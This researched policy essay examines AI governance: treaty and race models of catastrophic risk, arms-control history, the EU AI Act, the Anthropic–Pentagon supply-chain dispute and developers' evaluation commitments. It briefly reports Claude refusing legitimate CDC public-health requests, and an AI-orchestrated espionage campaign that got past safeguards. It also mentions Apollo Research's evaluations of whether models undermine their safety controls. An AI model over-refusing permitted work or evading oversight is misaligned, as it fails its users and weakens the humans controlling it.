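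They also find that the result depends on who decides. Suppose a government joins a treaty and then appoints an official to set its emissions. It will pick someone who cares more about the damage from emissions than it does, because the other members will then take more account of that damage. When every member does this, the modest terms become strict in practice and only a few countries stay in. If the officials also decide whether to join, the model can produce full membership and the best outcome from the governments' point of view. But governments would have to let officials with stronger views than their own decide whether to join, which seems unlikely for a matter of national security.

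### When one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe

So far we have assumed that a given amount of restraint is worth the same whichever developer exercises it. That assumption fits pollution better than it fits some dangers of AI, because if one developer loses control of a model, the care that nine others took may not help.

Suppose instead that each of ten developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. A strict deal that removes the risk from three developers leaves a chance of 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%. A modest deal that halves everyone's risk leaves 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

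The ranking changes if the danger is concentrated. Let three leaders carry a 5% risk each and seven others 0.2% each.

| Agreement | Ten developers at 2% | Three leaders at 5%, seven others at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Strict deal removing the risk from three developers (the leaders, where there are any) | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| Modest deal halving everyone's risk | 9.6% | 8.0% |

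When the individual risks are small, the total is nearly their sum, so an agreement removes roughly its members' share of the total risk multiplied by the fraction of that risk they eliminate. If ten developers pose equal risks, three of them carry 30% of the total, and eliminating all of their risk does less than halving everyone's. When the three leaders carry 15 of the 16.4 percentage points, about 91%, eliminating their risk alone does far more than halving everyone's. To match the strict deal, a universal agreement would have to cut every developer's risk by about 30% in the first case and about 91% in the second.

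The independence assumption is doubtful, because developers use similar methods and might share the same flaw. Dropping it does not change the ranking here. If a single flaw caused every developer's risk, so that they all failed together or not at all, the strict deal would leave a 2% risk and the modest one 1% with ten equal developers. With three dominant leaders, the strict deal would leave 0.2% and the modest one 2.5%.

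The reaction of outsiders matters more. If the leaders' withdrawal encouraged each of the seven others to accept a risk of about 1.2% instead of 0.2%, the strict deal would lose its whole advantage. The outsiders might race to fill the gap, or slow down because they had been copying the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, since there is less and less left to copy.

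Gan also finds that some limits on the leader lower its own risk but raise the world's. For example, a cap on the leader's monthly risk slows the leader mainly near the end of the race. The follower can then catch up when models are most dangerous, so two countries run that risk instead of one. All these figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show why a strict agreement has to include any rival close enough to take the lead. The best American model is only slightly ahead of the best Chinese one, so a deal among American companies alone probably leaves out too much of the danger.

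### Giving members different duties

The choice between strict and modest terms may be partly artificial. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off between wide membership and deep cooperation to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. His example is a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in which members vote on a single level of cooperation. Eleven states are ranked from the one that wants to pollute least to the one that wants to pollute most. If all eleven vote, they adopt the sixth state's preferred level, but if only the five cleanest join, they adopt the third state's, which means deeper cooperation. The two cleanest states could then pollute more than before and still comply.

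Real treaties seldom work like this. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for instance, allowed different members different levels of emissions. In Gilligan's model, states bargain over a separate duty for each member. Adding a reluctant state then does not loosen anyone else's duty, so there is no reason to keep it out, and larger agreements can be deeper.

A deal could combine the two agreements by setting stricter duties for the three leaders than for the seven others. If the leaders removed their risk and the others halved theirs, the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.7%, lower than under either agreement alone. California's SB 53 already divides duties this way, applying its heavier ones only to developers with large revenues.

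Giving members different duties does not remove the temptation to stay out, however. The ten developers in the first example are identical, and most of them still refuse the ambitious agreement because they benefit from it whether or not they join. Gilligan deals with this through bargaining rules under which a proposal fails if any invited state refuses. Bargaining then starts again, so a state cannot count on the others going ahead without it, though in practice they might.

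Countries that lead in AI also have a particular reason to resist stricter limits than other members accept, because they could lose their lead to those members. By contrast, a country that cuts its use of ozone-depleting chemicals faster than others pays more but does not give them a military advantage. An AI agreement that puts heavier duties on the leaders would probably need to increase the other members' duties as they catch up.

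### What past treaties show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for a trade-off between depth and participation in more than 200 global environmental treaties. They divided depth into several parts and compared how many countries ratified treaties with and without each one. They expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to put countries off, and assistance, procedures for settling disputes and a permanent secretariat to attract them.

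Bernauer and colleagues found that specific obligations, such as numerical targets, reduced participation in treaties, while monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Financial or technical assistance raised participation substantially, and dispute settlement also raised it. They conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

The finding gives some reason to keep inspections in an AI agreement, since dropping them may win few extra signatures. Governments are more likely to resist specific numerical limits, such as a cap on training compute. But the data include only concluded treaties, so they would miss talks that collapsed because a major power rejected inspectors, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge. Counting ratifications also gives a small country the same weight as the United States or China.

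High enough penalties could still deter a developer from joining. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models one developer that must find it worthwhile both to join an agreement and to obey it. In its worked example, low fines, poor detection or small membership benefits make the agreement fail before excessive fines do. This fits the treaty data, though the result depends on the values chosen.

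### Races between AI developers

In models of environmental agreements, an outsider enjoys cleaner air without contributing to the cleanup. An AI developer that stays out of an agreement may also win the market or gain a strategic lead while the others hold back. Several models from 2026 include this extra gain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three competing labs. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Each lab initially uses 50% of its computing power for research on stronger models, and the total risk of catastrophe during the race is 75%. Gan then limits that share for either one lab or all three, and lets any lab without a limit respond.

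| Limit on the research share | Risk if one lab accepts it | Risk if all three accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

In this case, a 10% limit on all three labs does more good than a near-total halt by one. When one lab almost stops, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, because each counts just a third of the danger it adds and speed improves its chance of winning. Even the 10% limit is a large concession, since it would cut research by four-fifths. A near-total halt by all three would be much better still, but each lab would gain by breaking it.

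The White House Accord sets no such limit. Its audits might lead the companies to put more effort into safety. Gan models this by raising the share of computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% at every lab. The labs respond by racing harder, using all their remaining computing power for research, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. This is still slightly better than one lab nearly stopping alone. But the accord does not require this increase, and the 75% starting risk is a judgement from a published scenario. When Gan uses a starting risk of 25% instead, a common limit still cuts the risk to about 4%.

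Under some conditions, a weak agreement might be all developers need. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of that maximum. If either firm's models get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a*, its rival's progress lowers it at rate *b*, and *h* is the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate.

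- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If *h* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*, keeping to a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. A voluntary agreement could achieve a lot just by convincing each firm that the other will slow down too. Below 0.5, it would fail without outside penalties, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Hidden progress makes cooperation harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds.

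Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both states pause in their own interest if both think it would be bad enough, and both race if neither does. In some cases in between, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

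Under other conditions, the leader wants to pause but the country behind it keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Reassuring the second country would not help, because it would gain by racing even if it fully trusted the leader. It would need to receive something in return for pausing, or to become more worried about the danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that states' incentives when they sign may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state. Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements and opinion polls as signs that concern is growing, but these are at best indirect evidence of what the American and Chinese governments would accept.

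A weak rule can also do harm if it covers the wrong parties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and specialist companies that adapt it for particular uses. If a regulator sets a low safety standard for the specialists alone, the developer can spend less on safety, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference. The finished product can then be less safe than it would be with no rule. In one numerical example, this happened in two of three areas of use. Adding a standard for the developer prevented it and made the products safer than they were with no rule.

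## Do limits on particular uses hold?

Governments have tried for more than a century to restrict how armies use new weapons, and simple rules have worked best. In a CNAS study of attempts at arms control since antiquity, Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on poison gas, biological weapons, exploding bullets and blinding lasers have mostly lasted. Rules that let submarines and bombers attack only certain targets collapsed during the world wars. Limits on particular uses of AI resemble those failed rules more than the bans.

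Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for survivors. German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain.

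The limits on bombing failed partly by accident. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians from the air. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, since Poland could hardly retaliate, but Germany and Britain avoided deliberately attacking each other's civilians for almost a year. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side went back to sparing civilians.

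Yet Britain and Germany never used gas on each other's cities, although both had large stocks of it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, attributed this to the clarity of the rule. Enemies who cannot negotiate freely need a line that each expects the other to recognise. "No gas" is "simple and unambiguous", while a rule allowing "some gas" would have to specify how much, where and in what circumstances. Scharre and Lamberth add that leaders could control gas by keeping it in central stores, whereas a lost bomber crew could accidentally break the rule against bombing cities.

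Whether a ban holds also depends on its wording. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that it had complied. The drafters of the ban on blinding lasers avoided this kind of loophole by defining the banned weapons by their purpose. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power, so better lasers do not make it obsolete.

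Some complicated rules have lasted too. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions have exceptions in their definitions, although they look absolute. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were intricate and still worked for years, probably because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. States have also violated simple bans. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention against them, and Syria used gas on its own people.

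The comparison may also be unfair to use limits, because states tend to accept full bans on weapons they can do without. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control. By 1939 armies knew that gas would not decide a war. Russia proposed a complete ban on submarines in 1899, but the other powers voted it down, and later rules on attacking merchant ships applied to a weapon that nobody had agreed to give up. Use limits would therefore have the worse record even if clarity made no difference. The best evidence that clarity does matter comes from the Second World War, when the same two governments kept the limit on gas and broke the limit on bombing.

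### Is "no AI for X" a clear line?

A promise to use no AI in war would be too vague to work. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise of "no industrialization" in the nineteenth century, because armies use AI for tasks as ordinary as scheduling repairs. A ban on one application can be much clearer, though each of the likely candidates has borderline cases.

| Proposed line | What blurs it | Who could notice a breach |
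|---|---|---|
| No AI decides to launch nuclear weapons | A person may decide on the basis of an AI's advice | Probably no other state |
| No weapon attacks people without human involvement | How much the person must know, and how long they have to object | Other states, sometimes, from how the weapon behaves |
| No mass surveillance of a country's own citizens | How many people count as a mass, and which data count as surveillance | Insiders, and perhaps courts |
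| No help with making biological weapons | Much of the same knowledge serves vaccine research | The developer, if it can monitor requests |

A gas attack was easy to recognise, but a missile that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that does not. A state could also pass an inspection and then install different software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors under that treaty measured neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same. No test of an AI model yet gives a result that experts would accept as readily.

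Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning a visible object instead. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, whatever software they run. This would be easier to check, but it would turn a use limit on AI into a full restriction on a kind of weapon. The approach would not work for AI help with pathogens, because the request and the answer are only text, which leaves no visible object to ban.

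Restraint in war also depended on the fear of retaliation in kind. The same fear could support a rule between the United States and China on autonomous weapons, provided each could see what the other was doing. It does not restrain a criminal who asks a model for help with a cyberattack. A developer has to rely on blocking such users' requests and closing their accounts.

### Limits that governments have agreed

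The most detailed legal list of forbidden uses is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Its prohibitions include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons.

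The rule on live face recognition in public places has more exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in certain serious crimes, generally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. This makes the rule a partial limit, like Schelling's "some gas". But the wartime record is a poor guide to whether it will hold, because a European court can decide what an exception means and a regulator can fine those who exceed it, while countries at war have nobody to do either.

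Article 5 of the AI Act does little about catastrophic risks, however. It mainly protects people's rights, and it does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Limits on military uses have so far come mostly from diplomacy. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the commitment in its written account of their meeting. The statement was narrow, did not define control, and included no way to check whether either side kept the commitment.

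Donald Trump and Xi discussed a wider limit in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account had a more general phrase about keeping AI "always under human control", and Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

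The 2024 commitment probably required neither country to give up much, as neither has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. It may still be useful as a shared limit, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol was in helping countries coordinate on not using gas. The 2026 version covers far more decisions and is harder to interpret. For example, an officer who approves targets faster than anyone could examine them is "involved" but adds little protection.

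Negotiators in Geneva will now have to deal with that problem. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

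Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states obey it, since countries have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. A clear statement of what a human operator must do, even if it isn't binding, could therefore achieve more than a binding treaty that left the matter vague. Delay makes limits harder to secure, because states give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces depend on it, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the number of autonomous weapons systems is rising.

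### How a developer enforces a use limit

The developer of a general-purpose model needs ways to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three ways Anthropic protects the public version of its model, Claude.

Anthropic trains the model to behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing some requests. Separate safeguards monitor the model while people use it and can sometimes intervene, because training is imperfect and users sometimes get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists forbidden applications.

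In mid-2025, Anthropic added classifiers for biological weapons, which detect and block dangerous output even when the main model has produced it. According to Observer, Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The same article puts Anthropic's projected 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%, which implies costs of about $2.7 billion. If all of that were spent on running models, and classifiers made up 5% of the cost for every model, they would cost about $135 million a year, or 3% of revenue. A competitor that left them out would gain only a small price advantage, so cost alone does not explain why a company would refuse to use them.

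Limits on particular uses can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presumably because public-health research can resemble what the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers on a fix, which relied on knowing who the customer was because the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose.

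Determined users still get around these limits. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The company discovered the campaign, closed the accounts and notified victims, so its safeguards limited how long the misuse lasted but did not prevent it. Reports of this kind cover only the misuse that a developer detects, so they cannot show what share goes undetected.

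All these measures assume that the developer can watch how people use its model. A government that runs the model on its own secure systems may not allow that. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. Anthropic set its limits on military use only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing them.

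### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for the public and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

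In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. In Anthropic's view, a promise to obey the law was not enough, because a surveillance programme could be legal even if Claude should not assist it.

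According to WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two limits would have prevented little that the department wanted to do, and the dispute was mainly about who decides. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026, he said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

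Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

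Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it due process and had violated one of the two laws. She accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, but not to punish one in this way.
- **Washington.** On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

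Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a bad motive. It decided that the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

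For other developers, the evidence that persuaded the majority may matter more than the legal distinction. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also counted past refusals against Anthropic, even though the company had resolved them. In one case, researchers at a government agency, apparently the CDC, could not get answers.

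If a developer builds a use limit into the model, a military customer can call the model unreliable. The developer can instead put the limit only in the contract, but then it has to trust the customer to comply. Anthropic's two disputed limits were contractual, and the department still argued that a company with such views might alter the model to enforce them.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what their equipment will do. But the two limits were already in the terms when the department bought Claude, and it could have avoided the uncertainty by choosing another model. His argument is a good reason to end the contract, but a weaker reason to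 forbid defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards. They argued that no company can promise safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. So far, nobody has shown that another developer weakened its terms because of the case.

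The appeals court may still change its ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, the court had not announced a decision.

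For now the department may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader description of its terms than the two limits in Lin's order.

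Anthropic has kept its limits and lost most of its business with the department. It could afford the loss because investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. Anthropic's refusal also does not stop the military from using another company's model for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. To prevent those uses, every capable supplier would have to insist on the same limits, or Congress would have to write them into law.

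## What does a commitment to evaluate models bind a developer to do?

An evaluation commitment requires little of a developer until one of its models comes close to the dangerous capability, which helps explain why nearly every leading developer has made one since 2023. The developer usually also chooses the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the commitment.

### One commitment in six parts

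Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls these promises "if-then commitments" in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic faced almost exactly this situation in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the one below.

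| Part of the commitment | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Threshold | The help is "significant" |
| Test | Several, including a trial in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and some without |
| Who runs it | Anthropic, with outside contractors |
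| What must follow | ASL-3 protections: filters that block dangerous answers, and stronger security against theft of the weights |
| Who is told | The public, in a report released with the model |

In the planning trial, people with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, according to Anthropic's report on the model. It is a matter of judgement whether a score two and a half times as high counts as "significant" help. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the model having crossed the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

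Karnofsky recommends a safety margin of this kind because practical tests only approximate the real danger. In the ideal experiment, testers would give novices a laboratory and the model, and count how many could make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers might instead have volunteers do similar work with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, most tests consisted only of questions about biology or chemistry. A poor score was reassuring only if the testers had tried hard to get the model's best performance, and a model might score well because it had memorised the questions.

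The response also varies between companies. In Karnofsky's example, a developer that cannot protect the weights from terrorists is barred from even storing the model. OpenAI's original framework barred the company from releasing models that still scored "high" for risk after safeguards, and from further developing those that still scored "critical". Google DeepMind named its danger levels but decided case by case which protections each required. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, the company promised either to pause or to "implement additional protocols".

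Someone inside the company has to make these decisions. At OpenAI, a staff group advises the leadership, and a board committee can delay a release until the company resolves a safety concern, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, welcomes this but points out that little is known about when and why the committee stepped in.

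A company can also change the promise itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the warning signs it would test for, before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy had general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old promise. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main list of revisions.

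### From the Seoul commitments to the EU's Code of Practice

Governments first took up the idea at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where they and leading companies agreed that governments should help test models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said companies should not be left to "mark their own homework", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

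In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a follow-up summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

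For that last promise, each company chose its own thresholds and ran its own tests, and nobody outside the company had the authority to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Although the promise looks as strict as a ban, a company could keep it by setting a threshold that no model was likely to reach.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gave a regulator a role in such commitments. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

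Signatories still write their own thresholds, but they must consider four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also say in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. By the time they release it, they must give the EU's AI Office a report with their reasoning and test results. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

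More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list.

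Meta had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, so it seems to have objected less to testing than to answering to a regulator. Its refusal did not free it from the Act. Companies that stay out still have to show by other means that they comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of 2024 revenue (about $165 billion) would be about $5 billion.

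The AI Office can therefore question a company's threshold, whereas the Seoul commitments let companies set thresholds as they liked. The office still depends mainly on evidence the company collects, and it has to judge whether a risk is "acceptable" without an agreed measure of such risks.

### When the promised response becomes costly

Karnofsky thought if-then commitments could unite people who disagree about AI. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon would expect strong protections to take effect soon too, while those who doubt the danger would expect to pay for little more than tests. But some companies may sign because they do not expect the condition to be met. Those companies discover what they have promised only when a model approaches the threshold, when it is most valuable and rivals are likely to have something similar.

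Anthropic reached that point in February 2026. Its policy had included a promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an October 2024 announcement that reaffirmed this promise. Version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors moved ahead. The new policy divides safety measures into those Anthropic will take alone and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

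Gan's model of three competing labs partly supports Kaplan's argument, because a near-total halt by one lab does far less good than a halt by all three. But in the model, the lone halt still cuts the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is a large benefit by most standards. A pause by a leading company might also persuade governments that the danger was real. Kaplan's argument was not new in 2026, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause only matters if it applies when others carry on.

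Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The condition that Anthropic must be in the lead adds to that risk, since the company could continue as long as it believed a rival was level with it.

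In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses make each company's standard depend partly on its least careful rival. They would do less harm in a common agreement, where a company could relax its limits only if another member broke the rules.

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It lost a customer by keeping those limits, but a pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers, and with it most of its revenue.

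Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure, including regular risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on AI models automating research and development. Its staff could read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An outside reviewer can show that a company's reasoning is weak, but the review does not oblige the company to stop.

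### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators could in principle watch a model during training, talk to the staff who build it and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The two companies have granted them very different terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
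|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, with internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow, preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls | Six people for four months, limited to agreed models, periods and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
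| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected versions of the model and records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential information and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI may request redactions |
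| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

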